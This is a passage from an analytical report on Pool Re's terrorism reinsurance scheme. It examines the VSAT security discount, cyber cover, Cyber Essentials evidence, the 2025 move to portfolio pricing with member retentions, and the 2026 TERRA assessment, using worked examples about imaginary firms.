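The published study, which the researchers had edited to remove details for security reasons, gave no loss in pounds for any of the 40 scenarios. Its only large figures in pounds came from earlier work on a blackout in the south and east of England, in which a hostile state and a disgruntled insider plant devices in electricity substations. Direct losses to the economy ranged from £7.2bn to £53.6bn. Pool Re would have paid little or none of this, because its cover excludes state-sponsored attacks and two of the three versions of the scenario involved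 no physical damage.

Pool Re planned to develop a model of cyber losses with the Cambridge researchers, and it may have had better private estimates later. But it had no public figure for the expected cost of cyber terrorism, and so none for how much a company's cyber security might reduce it.

### One credit for all kinds of security

Evan and colleagues warned that cyber terrorism cover could give companies a reason to neglect basic security. They recommended designing it to reward companies that kept up rigorous and regular cyber practices. An insurer could, for example, have a small team of consultants assess its clients continually, or require an annual penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems, and ask to see the results. They also suggested refusing cover to companies that had nobody responsible for installing security updates.

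Pool Re took a much lighter approach, giving policyholders the new cover whatever the state of their systems and letting large ones count their cyber security towards the general VSAT credit. The category on IT infrastructure and information security could have made up anywhere from 7% to 47% of the questions, depending on how many each category contained, and Pool Re's public descriptions do not give each category's weight in the result.

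A combined assessment has one advantage, since physical and digital security overlap. Pool Re's *Counter-terrorism security for business premises* (2022), which VSAT drew on, recommends electronic access control that connects to doors, gates and lifts over a network. Such a system makes it harder for an intruder to walk in but gives hackers something new to attack. VSAT could at least include questions about both risks.

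The disadvantage is that much of information security protects things Pool Re does not insure. Encrypting customer records, for example, makes a data breach less harmful but does not prevent a fire. If VSAT gave credit for such measures, Pool Re was partly rewarding companies for reducing other insurers' claims.

Pool Re appears never to have offered a separate discount for cyber security, or to have accepted Cyber Essentials, the government's cyber security certificate, as a way to earn the credit. Neither is in Willis Towers Watson's summary of the 2018 discounts. In the BIBA guide, Steve Coates, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, wrote that the scheme would probably make more use of discounts, and mentioned a new Pool Re guide to reducing cyber risk. The only security discount he described was the existing credit, and Telfer-Maleary still named no third route to it in about 2024. A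 Cyber Essentials certificate might still have helped a company with some of VSAT's questions.

One explanation is that Pool Re charged nothing extra to cover remote digital interference, so it had no cyber premium to discount. Any discount for a certificate would have reduced the premium for covering bombs and fires.

On the other hand, Pool Re had already rewarded participation in Crowded Places without evidence that it reduced claims. The government also wanted insurers to promote its Cyber Essentials certificate, and Marsh's *UK Cyber Security*, an early report by the government and the insurance industry, recommended that they do so. Pool Re could have accepted the certificate at little administrative cost, and doing so would have given it a check that VSAT lacked.

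### Two ways of checking

The government launched the Cyber Essentials certification scheme in 2014. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on who can use which accounts, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of the company's systems.

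| | VSAT | Cyber Essentials | Cyber Essentials Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security in general, with IT as one of five categories | Five technical controls | The same five controls |
| Who checks the answers | Nobody outside the company; software scores them | An outside assessor | An outside assessor and an independent tester |
| How long a pass lasts | Three years | One year | One year |

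Suppose Ferriby, the clothing chain, believes it installs security updates on all its tills within two weeks, but 30 of its 300 tills have stopped updating. VSAT would accept the company's answer. A basic Cyber Essentials assessor might ask for more detail, but would probably accept it too. A tester who examined ten tills at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 30.

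The certificate's shorter life also matters, because new software flaws appear constantly. A bollard that was adequate in 2022 is probably still adequate in 2025, but a computer left without updates for three years is not.

Cyber Essentials is narrower, however, and its designers had ordinary attackers in mind. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that they chose controls against internet attacks that use publicly known tools. They rejected other suggested controls partly because each would have made certification harder and more expensive. The required controls might stop a terrorist from getting into a building's control systems through an old, well-known flaw. The certificate offers much less assurance against a patient team with engineering expertise, which the worst of the Cambridge scenarios required.

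### Whether certified companies claim less

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation*, commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and published in October 2024, cites 2022 data suggesting that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy. A government speech given the same day, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, gave a higher figure of 92%, from "recent insurance data". The NCSC brochure also uses 92%.

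Neither figure measures the effect of certification alone, because companies that seek a certificate may have been safer to begin with. The 606 current or former certificate holders surveyed for the evaluation thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluation notes that they may be more inclined towards good security, but may also be overconfident. Certificate holders are a small minority of businesses. *Cyber Essentials statistics*, published by CyberSmart, a company in the certification business, reports that 46,245 certificates were issued in the year to June 2026, equivalent to about 3% of businesses with employees.

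The effect of selection depends on how many claims certified companies would have made without the scheme, which nobody has published. If 10 in every 100 uncertified companies claim in a year, a 92% reduction means 0.8 claims per 100 certified companies. If those 100 certified companies would otherwise have made four claims, certification prevented 3.2 of them, or four-fifths. If they would have made only one, it prevented a fifth of a claim. Selection could explain the whole difference only if certified companies were already about 12 times less likely to claim, or five times on the 80% figure. Twelve times seems implausible, but five is possible if many of the uncertified companies had neglected the basics.

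Two other findings suggest that the controls themselves have some effect. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35% of holders, was that government contracts required it. Those companies were not simply volunteering because they were careful, although firms that win government contracts may still be better run than average. The evaluation also cites 2015 technical research by Such and colleagues, who found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities they considered, and that none were mitigated without them. Selection cannot explain that result, because it concerns the controls and not the kind of company that adopts them, but it does assume that companies implement the controls properly.

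The government cannot settle the question with its own records. In December 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told an MP in a written answer (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*, 2025) that the government knew which organisations held certificates but had no data on whether they had reported an incident in the past year. He relied on the insurance data instead. An insurer could get better evidence by comparing the same companies' claims before and after certification, especially companies that a contract had required to get certified.

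Even a clear result would help Pool Re only a little, because the claims in these figures come from cyber insurance policies, which mainly cover losses such as stolen data, interrupted business and the cost of responding to an attack. Pool Re's cyber cover applies only when a hacker damages a building, and nobody has data on enough of those losses to compare them.

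## How many businesses used the discount, and what it was worth

Pool Re appears to have published only one count of the businesses that received its security credit. According to its *Annual Report 2019*, more than 250 clients of Pool Re's members had received a lower premium by March 2020. They qualified through either VSAT or the police assessment, PSIA, and Pool Re did not give separate figures for the two.

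### One count and a growth rate

The credit was then nearly four and a half years old. Insurance Post had mentioned 800 businesses in connection with the credit's start, so even if all 250 clients who got a discount had come through the police, they would equal only about a third of those 800.

Pool Re also did not say how much property the 250 clients owned. If each owned £50m, the minimum for VSAT, the credit applied to £12.5bn of property, or about 0.6% of the £2.2tn that Pool Re then reinsured. If each owned £1bn, it applied to about 11%.

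Pool Re's later reports are vaguer. In the *Annual Report 2020*, chief executive Julian Enoizi called VSAT the company's flagship risk management product but did not say how many businesses used it. The Treasury's review of Pool Re, which ended in March 2022, was an obvious occasion to publish figures. In describing its outcome in the *Annual Report 2021* (2022), Enoizi listed risk mitigation among the agreed areas of work but mentioned neither VSAT nor the credit.

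Pool Re's *Annual Report 2022–23* (2023) records only that the number of businesses using VSAT had increased. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) put the increase at 40%. Neither report gives a starting figure, so a 40% rise could mean 20 more businesses or 200. The figure also covers all businesses that used the tool, some of which presumably fell short of the standard and got no credit.

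Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) lists the company's progress on risk mitigation year by year. The list for 2024–25 includes nine risk management reports, more than 60 assessments of the threat to particular sectors and 10,000 podcast downloads, but nothing on VSAT, although Pool Re could presumably have counted the certificates too.

### What 10% came to

Based on Pool Re's accounts, the 10% credit would have been worth about £1,145 a year to a policyholder with £100m insured at the average rate. In the year to March 2025, the last under the tariff, Pool Re's premium income was £263.3m, and it reinsured £2.3tn of property and business income. That is an average premium of about £114.50 for every £1m insured, or about £11,450 for £100m.

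The same calculation for earlier years shows how slowly the credit grew in pounds.

| Year | Premium income | Amount reinsured | Average premium for £100m | Credit | Value of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £317.1m | £2.2tn | £14,400 | 5% | £720 |
| 2021 | £279.4m | £2.0tn | £13,950 | 7.5% | £1,050 |
| 2024–25 | £263.3m | £2.3tn | £11,450 | 10% | £1,145 |

The value of the discount varied by postcode. A central London building charged three times the average rate would have earned about £3,400 a year, and a warehouse in a small town much less than the £1,145 average. Ferriby, the imaginary clothing chain, had a tariff premium of £50,000 on £140m of property. That is about three times the average rate, which is possible for a chain with most of its property value in city centres. At the average rate, its credit would have been about £1,600 a year instead of £5,000.

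Owners outside central London saved more than twice as much from the general price cuts of October 2022, whatever their security was like.

The credit was also small compared with the cost of protecting a building. A VSAT credit lasted three years, so it was worth about £3,435 in total on £100m of property. The costs in the next table are illustrative.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Cost over three years | Share covered by the credit |
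|---|---|---|---|
| One guard for 12 hours every night | £15 an hour | £197,100 | 2% |
| Vehicle barriers | £100,000, lasting 20 years | £15,000 | 23% |
| One hour of training for 200 staff, once | £15 an hour for each person | £3,000 | All of it |

The credit could therefore pay for some training, a rewritten emergency plan or a few new locks, but it was far too small to pay for a guard.

The assessment also took staff time. If Ferriby's head of security spent two minutes on each of 1,000 questions, she would need about 33 hours. At £30 an hour, that would cost about £1,000, or about a fifth of what the credit would be worth to Ferriby over three years at the average rate.

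A landlord with £5bn of property would save about £57,000 a year at the average rate, enough to employ someone to manage security across the portfolio. But it would also have about 50 times as many doors and car parks to protect as a landlord with £100m, so the discount would cover no larger a share of the cost of guards or barriers.

### When a discount changes a decision

An owner who installs barriers gets more from them than a lower terrorism premium. They may stop ram-raiders, reassure tenants and protect people on the pavement. The discount changes the owner's decision only if two things are true: the measure costs more than these other benefits are worth to the owner, and the discount is large enough to cover the difference. If C is the annual cost, B the value of the other benefits and D the discount the owner actually receives, the condition is:

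0 < C − B ≤ D

Suppose barriers cost £5,000 a year and the discount is £1,145. An owner who values the other benefits at £6,000 a year would install the barriers even without the discount. An owner who values those benefits at £2,000 would lose £3,000 a year on the barriers before the discount, and the discount is too small to make up the loss. The discount changes the decision only for owners who value the other benefits at between £3,855 and £5,000.

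Whether the discount is good value depends on how many owners fall in that range. If 100 owners had other benefits spread evenly between nothing and £10,000 a year, 50 would install barriers without a discount, and the discount would persuade about 11 more. Pool Re would pay credits to all 61, which would cost it about £70,000 a year. That is more than £6,000 for each extra set of barriers, which is more than the barriers cost. If the benefits were instead spread evenly between nothing and £5,000, nobody would install barriers without a discount. The discount would then persuade about 23 owners, and each would cost Pool Re £1,145.

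A discount like this therefore works best for measures that few owners would take without it but many are close to taking. Evacuation drills may be an example. Pool Re's VSAT credit rewarded a company for reaching an overall standard, rather than for taking these measures in particular. A company one cheap improvement short of the standard had a strong reason to make it. A company far below had to pay for several improvements to earn the same credit, and one already above the standard earned nothing extra for doing more.

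### Who paid for the credit

The discount came off companies' "Pool Re rates" (Insurance Insider, *Pool Re begins discounts for good risk management*, 2015), so it first reduced Pool Re's income. But Pool Re shared that income with the Treasury and its members, so they bore much of the cost.

Suppose Pool Re granted a credit of £1,000. Half of all premiums went to the Treasury, so the Treasury received £500 less. Pool Re's surplus fell by the other £500, and because the Treasury also took a quarter of the surplus, it lost another £125. Members shared in the surplus through a dividend that the board set each year. For both 2022–23 and 2024–25, the dividend equalled the Treasury's quarter of the surplus. On that basis, members also lost £125, and the remaining £250 came out of Pool Re's fund.

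The Treasury therefore bore about 62% of the cost of each credit, although it would have been the last to gain from any reduction in claims, because it lends money only after a loss passes about £13bn. If good security prevented a £10m fire, the saving would go to the member insurer and perhaps to Pool Re. The government had other reasons to pay, since the measures could also save lives and reduce the strain on the emergency services.

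The total was small. If 250 policyholders with £100m each had received the credit in 2024–25, it would have cost about £286,000, or 0.1% of premium income. With £1bn each, it would have cost about £2.9m. But after the 2022 review, Pool Re could invest up to 1% of its fund each year, or about £70m, in activities that make the UK safer from attack. By March 2024 it had put money into counter-drone trials and biometric checks at the border.

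Members did not have to pass the saving on, and when VSAT launched in 2018 Insurance Journal reported only that it would "enable" them to offer a 5% discount. But there are reasons to think most large policyholders got most of the saving. Members usually charged close to the tariff, and policyholders sent in their own certificates, so they knew their insurer was paying less. Pool Re described the 250 clients as having received discounted premiums, though it gave no amounts. If a member kept half the saving, a policyholder with £100m of property gained about £570 a year, and the range of owners whose decision the discount could change was half as wide.

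### Too few attacks to measure

Even with a full list of recipients, Pool Re could not have shown that the credit reduced its losses, because for most of the credit's life there were no losses to reduce. Its annual reports from 2019 onwards all give the same total of 13 certified events for which it had paid claims. The synagogue fire of March 2026 cost Pool Re nothing because the claim did not exceed the insurer's retention.

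An absence of attacks on certificate holders would be very little evidence that the credit reduced the risk. Suppose the credit had no effect and each of the 250 businesses had a one in 10,000 chance of being attacked in any year. It would take 120 years for the chance of no attacks on the group to fall to one in 20.

Recent attacks have also tended not to cause the losses Pool Re mainly covers. Enoizi wrote in March 2020 that Great Britain had seen three terrorist incidents in the previous year. They were simple attacks on unprotected targets and caused no property damage, although one killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall in London. According to Pool Re's database, about two-thirds of terrorist attacks in western Europe since 2014 would not have triggered a policy that covered only property damage.

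Selection is also a problem, as it is with Cyber Essentials. Companies that already had good security had the least work to do to earn the credit, so they were probably more likely to apply.

Pool Re could have avoided some of this by measuring security instead of losses. Companies could repeat the assessment, so Pool Re had, or could have had, scores from before and after they made improvements. It could have published the average change without identifying any company, though scores might have risen partly because companies got better at answering the questions.

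The £50m threshold offered a better test. Companies with £45m of property were probably much like companies with £55m, but only the second group could earn the VSAT credit. If police advisers had visited a few dozen companies from each group and found better security in the second, the credit would have been a plausible reason. Such a study would have shown whether the discount changed what owners did, though not whether it prevented attacks.

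### Where a deterred attacker goes

Better security at one building may lead terrorists to attack another instead. Suppose two offices each face a one in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that would cause £50m of damage, so each has an expected loss of £5,000 a year. Barriers at the first office halve its risk, which saves £2,500 a year. If half of the deterred attacks move to the second office, its expected loss rises by £1,250, which reduces the total saving to £1,250, and if all of them move, there is no saving.

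Pool Re's saving would also depend on who insured the second building. In 2019 it estimated that it reinsured about 85% of the terrorism insurance market, but it puts the share of small and medium-sized businesses without terrorism cover at about 95%. If barriers at an insured shopping centre pushed an attack onto a street of uninsured shops, Pool Re's claims would fall and its discount would look like a success, but the shopkeepers would bear the loss.

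This problem is central to *Insurance, self-protection, and the economics of terrorism* (2005), by the economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani. They argued that owners may protect themselves more than is good for society, because each owner ignores the risk that its precautions shift onto others. Government support for terrorism insurance can then be justified partly because it makes owners less inclined to take such precautions. On this view, a security discount in a government-backed scheme works against one reason for having it.

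The argument that security measures displace attacks to other targets is strongest for precautions an attacker can see, such as bollards and guards. It is much weaker for blast-resistant glass, sprinklers or a well-rehearsed evacuation, which reduce the harm from an attack without making the building look like a harder target. VSAT covered both kinds, and Pool Re gave the same credit for a pass however a company achieved it. A discount designed to limit displacement would have given more weight to the measures that reduce harm.

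It is difficult to say how much displacement happens in Britain. The three incidents Enoizi described all involved unprotected targets, which fits displacement but also fits a simpler explanation, that attackers with knives look for people in the open and never considered a defended building. Some deterred attackers may give up, and others may be caught while they look for a new target. A reasonable guess is that visible security moves some attacks and prevents others.

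### The case that advice mattered more

The discount was small, so the best defence of VSAT may be that it gave companies useful advice. Pool Re promised on its web page that the tool would help organisations find and deal with their weaknesses. The clothing retailer Next didn't mention a discount in its testimonial, but called the return on its investment "incredibly high". The property services firm JLL valued the guidance partly because it also helped against other kinds of crime.

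Advice can change decisions that a small discount cannot. If an owner learns from an assessment that the £5,000 barriers would also prevent £2,000 a year of ram-raiding losses the owner had overlooked, that strengthens the case for buying them more than a £1,145 credit does. An adviser might also point out that moving a delivery entrance would provide most of the same protection for £500. Advice like this raises the owner's estimate of B or lowers C, possibly by thousands of pounds.

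The two testimonials do little to support this case. Next predicted that its continuing work would "ultimately" improve its risk management, and neither company said what it spent afterwards or how good its security had been before.

Pool Re has published a better example, but for a different service. Its consulting arm, Pool Re Solutions, studied the King's Cross estate in London, a 67-acre site with shops, offices and public spaces, for the property company Argent. The consultants surveyed the site, chose several credible worst-case attacks and used computer models of blast to estimate the damage and rebuilding time. Argent's senior estate manager said the clarity of the recommendations was "pivotal" in securing a budget for improvements. Pool Re reported that the improvements included better protection against vehicles.

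Pool Re selected this testimonial, and the same manager said Argent already had good procedures. But it describes how the King's Cross study gave managers an estimate of loss in pounds, which they could compare with the cost of a barrier. VSAT gave them only a red, amber or green rating for each category. A finance director may find it easier to reject a request to change amber to green than one backed by an estimate of the loss.

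Studies of that kind reach few companies. Pool Re completed nine risk management reports in 2024–25 and six such projects in 2025–26. VSAT could serve hundreds of companies at once, so it could have done more good in total even if its advice was much weaker than a site study's. That depends on how many users acted on its advice, which Pool Re could have found out by asking them a year later.

It is unclear whether use of VSAT grew because companies wanted the advice or the discount. The 40% rise in the year to March 2024 followed the increase in the credit to 10%, which suggests that money mattered. But Pool Re had also redesigned VSAT in 2022 to make it easier to navigate and quicker to complete. In May 2023 the government introduced a draft of Martyn's Law, which would require venues to prepare for attacks. Venue owners who expected new legal duties had a reason to want a free assessment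 regardless of the discount.

Pool Re's behaviour is also ambiguous. It raised the credit three times, so it probably didn't think advice alone was enough to attract users. But the discount may have worked mainly as an advertisement, giving brokers something to mention at renewal and security managers a reason to ask for time to complete the questions. By July 2025, three months after the tariff ended, Pool Re's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) no longer listed VSAT among Pool Re Solutions' key services. A year earlier, the list had described the tool and its 10% credit together.

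## Portfolio pricing in 2025 and a graded assessment in 2026

On 1 April 2025, Pool Re began portfolio pricing, charging each member one annual price instead of calculating a premium for each policyholder. The security credit had been a percentage off the policyholder's premium, so it was unclear what the credit could now apply to.

Pool Re changed how it and its members divided losses and premiums, but not the cover itself. Pool Re (2025) told the market that the fundamental rules would stay the same and that cover above a member's retention would still be unlimited.

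### What the price list left out

In a 2024 note explaining the change to members, Pool Re conceded that the tariff did not account for the size and shape of a member's portfolio, or how much of it one attack could damage.

Suppose two members each insure ten office blocks worth £100m apiece, all in the same tariff zone. One member's blocks are in ten different towns and the other's are all on one street. Under the tariff, both members paid the same. Suppose also that each town, and the street, has a one in 1,000 chance a year of a bomb that destroys every insured block there, and that each member pays the first £50m of its losses itself. The first member has about a one in 100 chance of losing £100m, so Pool Re expects to pay it £500,000 a year. The second has a one in 1,000 chance of losing £1bn, so Pool Re expects to pay it £950,000 a year. If the street were bombed, Pool Re would also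 have to pay the full £950m at once.

The note also acknowledged that the tariff had largely determined what British businesses paid for terrorism cover. Insurers had little reason to work out their own prices. Pool Re wanted them to price terrorism like any other risk and to keep more of the risk themselves, as the Treasury had asked. An insurer that sets its own price can also decide how much to discount it for a security measure such as a vehicle barrier.

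### From exposure return to annual price

Each member must send Pool Re an annual exposure return by 15 August. According to Pool Re's scheme guide, the return lists the property that the member insures against terrorism, with its value and postcode. It also records any loss limit and the indemnity period, which is the longest time a policy will pay for lost trade. Together, the returns contain more than two million rows of data a year.

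Pool Re runs the returns through its own risk model, which simulates many possible years of attacks. The model covers 350,000 postcodes, whereas the tariff had four zones, and estimates the size of losses expected only once in 100 or 250 years. Pool Re has started to score sites by terrorists' intent and capability, and according to its latest annual report, these scores are now part of the model. The model can therefore assign different risks to a famous landmark and an anonymous office next door, even though the tariff priced them alike.

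In about September, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer decides how much of the year's losses members should bear between them, and the board approves the figure. Pool Re then works out each member's minimum retention:

minimum retention = total retention for the scheme × (member's premium ÷ all members' premiums)

The chief underwriting officer also sets a figure for each member, and the higher of the two applies. Suppose Calder, an imaginary insurer, pays £2.7m of the £270m that all members pay, or 1%. If the total retention is £500m, the formula gives Calder a minimum of £5m.

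Pool Re then adjusts the model's price to avoid sudden jumps, a step it calls smoothing. It says it applies the same method to every member, but the scheme guide does not give the formula. If the model put Calder's price at £3.6m and Pool Re closed a third of the gap each year, Calder would pay £3m in the first year and £3.2m in the second. Smoothing would also delay any reward for a safer portfolio. At the same rate, a member whose modelled price fell by £900,000 would save only £300,000 in the first year. For 2026–27 Pool Re stopped linking its prices to the old scheme, so members' prices may now follow the model more closely.

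Members see their terms on FORTRESS, Pool Re's online underwriting system, from about November. The premium is normally fixed for the year from 1 April, and members pay it in four equal instalments. Pool Re can revise it if a member's exposure differs materially from the return, for example by more than 25%. If Calder persuaded 100 clients to install barriers in May, its price would stay the same until at least the following April.

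### A lower price for a higher retention

A member can choose to keep more of its losses than its minimum in return for a lower premium. Suppose Calder's possible losses from bombs and other conventional attacks in a year are as follows.

| Calder's losses in the year | Chance | Pool Re pays if Calder keeps £5m | Pool Re pays if Calder keeps £7.5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4m | 2% | nothing | nothing |
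| £20m | 1% | £15m | £12.5m |
| £2bn | 0.1% | £1,995m | £1,992.5m |
| Average cost to Pool Re each year | | £2,145,000 | £2,117,500 |

Raising the retention by half saves Pool Re an average of £27,500 a year, about 1% of Calder's £2.7m premium. If Pool Re took that amount off the premium, Calder would gain nothing on average and would take on a one in 91 chance each year of paying an extra £2.5m. Pool Re therefore has to cut the premium by more than that to make the higher retention attractive. In a 2024 note, Pool Re predicted that "pricing incentives" would gradually make the minimum retention a worse deal.

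Pool Re reported that the amount members would bear after a loss rose by 63% for 2025–26. Much of this rise seems to have been voluntary, since the first year's minimums matched members' old limits for a single attack.

Members had agreed to pay much more after a single large attack, but perhaps no more in a year with several, because the old scheme also had a higher limit for the whole year. If that limit had grown in line with the single-attack limit after 2020, it would have been about £451m just before the change, and members' new yearly total was £452m. The further rise in April 2026 would be an increase for both a single attack and a whole year.

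Members also paid about as much as before. Pool Re's premium income was £263.3m in 2024–25 and £266.7m in 2025–26, while the total value it reinsured stayed at £2.3tn. The two years are not strictly comparable because the new scheme changed when Pool Re counts premiums as income. Even so, members who chose a higher retention seem to have paid less than they would have with the minimum retention, but not less than they paid the year before.

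### Separate retentions for unconventional attacks

Each member now has two yearly retentions. One applies to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks, which Pool Re calls non-conventional. The other applies to all other attacks, including those using bombs, fire or vehicles. Pool Re expected some members to pass on as much of the non-conventional risk as they could while keeping more of the other risk.

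The scheme guide gives examples for a member with a retention of £5m for non-conventional attacks and £7.5m for conventional ones. The most the member can pay in a year is the higher of the two, £7.5m.

| Losses in the year | Member pays | Pool Re pays |
|---|---|---|
| £14.6m of damage from a conventional attack | £7.5m | £7.1m |
| £10.66m of damage from a non-conventional attack | £5m | £5.66m |
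| £6.485m of damage from non-conventional attacks and £4.175m from conventional ones | £7.5m | £3.16m |
| £14.6m of trade lost through a conventional attack that did not damage the policyholder's property | £3m | £11.6m |

Without the overall cap, the member in the third row would have paid £9.175m. The last row shows a smaller limit, within each retention, for trade lost without physical damage.

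Within 28 days of the Treasury's certificate, Pool Re decides which retention applies. A member that disagrees can ask a senior insurance barrister for a binding decision.

These rules affect how much an insurer cares about different kinds of security. If hackers started the £10m fire in the imaginary Leeds office block, this member would pay £5m, ignoring any deductible. If someone started the same fire with a petrol bomb, the member would pay £7.5m. The member therefore has less of its own money at stake in the building's network security than in the building's gates.

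### What became of the 10% credit

Pool Re's documents on the new scheme neither renew the security credit nor abolish it, and two of its publications conflict.

The guide to the new scheme, which began in April 2025, lists discounts only for loss limits. But a copy of Pool Re's website archived in June 2025 still offered the 10% credit to companies that passed VSAT.

The text on this copy of Pool Re's website is probably out of date. Its news items include a December update on terrorism in November 2024 and the annual threat report for 2024, which suggests that the text dates from the winter before the change.

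The rest of the evidence also suggests that the credit ended with the tariff. In April 2025 Pool Re removed the Underwriting Manual, which had governed premium calculations, from its contract with members. The new guide that replaced it is not legally binding.

Pool Re could have kept the credit under portfolio pricing. It kept discounts of up to 10% for loss limits, which apply to individual locations and have a column in the exposure return, and it could have added a column for security certificates in the same way. The guide describes no such column. It mentions two spare columns for extra information, where a member could write "passed VSAT", but nothing in the guide suggests that this would lower the member's price. Pool Re also sends members a circular each year with the final instructions for the return, so it could ask about security there without changing the guide.

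Pool Re most likely stopped giving the credit after 31 March 2025. The 2025–26 annual report mentions VSAT only in its list of progress up to March 2024. Pool Re does not appear to have announced VSAT's closure, but in June 2026 it launched another assessment that does much the same job.

Some companies must have had time left on their certificates. A landlord that passed in January 2025 would have expected a discount until early 2028. The guide's appendix on the transition covers how Pool Re would correct old errors and refund more than £115m in premiums that members had paid in advance, but it has no rule for unexpired certificates. An insurer could still honour one, though probably at its own expense.

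### What an insurer gains from a secure building

The credit has probably gone, but an insurer that keeps part of a loss still gains when a client prevents it. Suppose Calder insures a £20m office block with a one in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that destroys it. Vehicle barriers halve that chance, which reduces the expected loss by £1,000 a year. With a retention of £7.5m, Calder would pay 37.5% of the loss, so £375 of the saving goes to Calder and the other £625 to Pool Re and the reinsurers and government behind it.

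If Calder's retention had been £4.6m before a 63% rise, its share of the saving would then have been £230. This happens to be almost the same as the old credit on a £20m building, which was £229, or 10% of a £2,290 premium at the average tariff rate in 2024–25. On these assumptions, an insurer could now afford to give a careful client a larger discount than Pool Re did.

Calder probably would not offer a discount for the barriers. It would first have to find out about them, and a £500 survey would use up more than a year's gain. It would also have to know that barriers halve the risk, which Pool Re never showed. The old credit cost insurers little because the Treasury and Pool Re's fund paid most of it. Calder would now pay for the whole discount, and Pool Re would not charge it less, because the exposure return does not record the barriers.

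Retentions give insurers a stronger incentive to prevent smaller attacks. Suppose a warehouse has a one in 2,000 chance a year of an arson attack that causes £2m of damage, and better fences and cameras halve that chance. This saves an average of £500 a year, all of which goes to Calder because the loss is smaller than its retention. Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, said in the 2025–26 report that attacks had been shifting from large bombs to events designed to harm people, and that simpler methods could still cause significant damage. The synagogue fire in March 2026 is an example, and Pool Re paid nothing towards it.

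This incentive can disappear partway through a year. Once Calder has paid £7.5m of conventional losses, Pool Re pays any further conventional losses until the end of March, however badly protected the buildings are. The guide also expressly allows members to buy reinsurance for their retentions from other companies. A member that did so would pass on much of its own stake.

### TERRA: a grade without a set discount

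In June 2026 Pool Re launched the Terrorism Risk and Resilience Assessment (TERRA), a self-assessment for policyholders with several properties. It lets insurers learn about a client's security without sending a surveyor. As Wells reported in *Pool Re launches TERRA to help policyholders manage terrorism risk* (2026), the tool first ranks a company's sites by terrorist threat, so that the company assesses the most threatened ones. It then compares each site with guidance from the police and the National Protective Security Authority, the government body that advises on physical security. The company receives an overall grade, recommendations and a downloadable pack that it can show to insurers.

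| | VSAT | TERRA |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sites | Apparently up to the company | Software ranks sites by threat |
| Who answers the questions | The company | The company |
| Result | Colour ratings, and a certificate for reaching the minimum standard | An overall grade |
| What the insurer receives | The certificate | A pack showing how closely the sites follow official guidance |
| Effect on the premium | A discount set by Pool Re | Left to each insurer |

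Neither Wells nor Sims, who also reported the launch, mentioned any discount or said that grades would affect what members pay Pool Re. Tom Clementi, Pool Re's chief executive, said he believed the platform would bring "greater recognition of effective risk management within underwriting discussions". A company with a high grade can therefore use it in negotiations, but has no right to a lower price.

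Suppose Ferriby, the imaginary clothing chain, pays Calder £55,000 a year for terrorism cover, and Calder expects to pay an average of £12,000 a year in claims from its own retention. If Calder believed that a top grade meant losses would be a quarter lower, it would expect to save £3,000 a year and could offer Ferriby a discount of up to about 5%. If it had no view on what the grade meant for losses, it might offer nothing. Calder might also give a discount for commercial reasons, for example to keep Ferriby's much larger fire and flood policy.

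TERRA corrects some of VSAT's weaknesses. Ferriby could not assess only its newest shops, because the software would prioritise the most threatened ones. A grade can also reward improvements that a pass mark cannot, though this depends on whether insurers charge different prices for different grades and on how many grades there are.

A company that gives its insurer a TERRA pack is also making clearer claims about its own risk than one that sends only a VSAT certificate, so careless answers are more likely to bring legal penalties for misstating a risk. Neither report of the launch mentioned visits or other outside checks, so the threat of penalties may be the main safeguard against inaccurate answers.

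Companies could be less frank for the same reason. A company with a poor grade will not want to show it to anyone, but the Insurance Act 2015 requires businesses to disclose important facts they know about their risk, and an insurer might argue after an attack that the grade was one of them. Some security managers may decide it is safer not to take the assessment. VSAT's confidentiality made this less of a worry.

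It is too early to tell whether TERRA affects prices. Pool Re launched it three months after most members had renewed their reinsurance, and insurers have had little time to compare graded companies' claims with those of other companies. Attacks are so rare that insurers may never have enough claims to make that comparison.

### A discount for insuring small firms

Pool Re introduced one new discount in April 2026, unrelated to security. Members pay less for reinsurance if they include terrorism cover as standard in property policies for small and medium-sized businesses, at little or no extra cost to the customer.

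The discount is meant to close the gap in small firms' terrorism cover. In early 2025, Pool Re began consulting insurers, brokers and trade bodies about making terrorism cover a standard part of small firms' policies, as it had been before 1993 (Pool Re, 2025). The consultation confirmed that the gap is large. Many uninsured firms probably don't know that they lack cover. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism, a shop without terrorism cover gets nothing for its burnt stock, even though its policy covers fire.

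Pool Re kept the financial regulators informed while it designed the scheme, and the board approved it in February 2026. The annual report does not give the size of the discount. It estimates that an insurer will need six to nine months to change its systems and start issuing the new policies. In his interview for the report, which was published in July, Gray was still looking forward to the first member making the change.

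This discount is easier to administer than one for security. Pool Re only has to read the standard policies of perhaps a few dozen insurers to see whether they include terrorism cover. For a security discount, it would have to check thousands of locks, cameras and emergency plans.

A security discount would make little sense for such small customers. Reinsuring a firm with £500,000 of property would have cost about £57 a year at the average tariff rate. A 10% discount would have saved less than £6 a year, too little to pay for even basic security measures. Insuring everyone as standard also prevents adverse selection among small firms.

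The new cover slightly weakens firms' financial reasons to protect themselves, because a shopkeeper who would have borne the whole loss no longer will. The effect is probably tiny, since few shopkeepers without terrorism insurance were installing vehicle barriers to save money, and most attacks that damage their shops would be aimed at something else nearby.

Pool Re also tried to get more firms to buy cover for trade lost when an attack closes the area but does not damage their property. It cut its rate for this cover by 60% and reduced how much of the loss members must bear themselves. With the Treasury's agreement, it let smaller firms buy the cover even if they had no equivalent cover for other causes. A knife attack can close a street for days without damaging any property, so this cover may be more useful to a café than cover for bomb damage.

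### A legal duty instead of a discount

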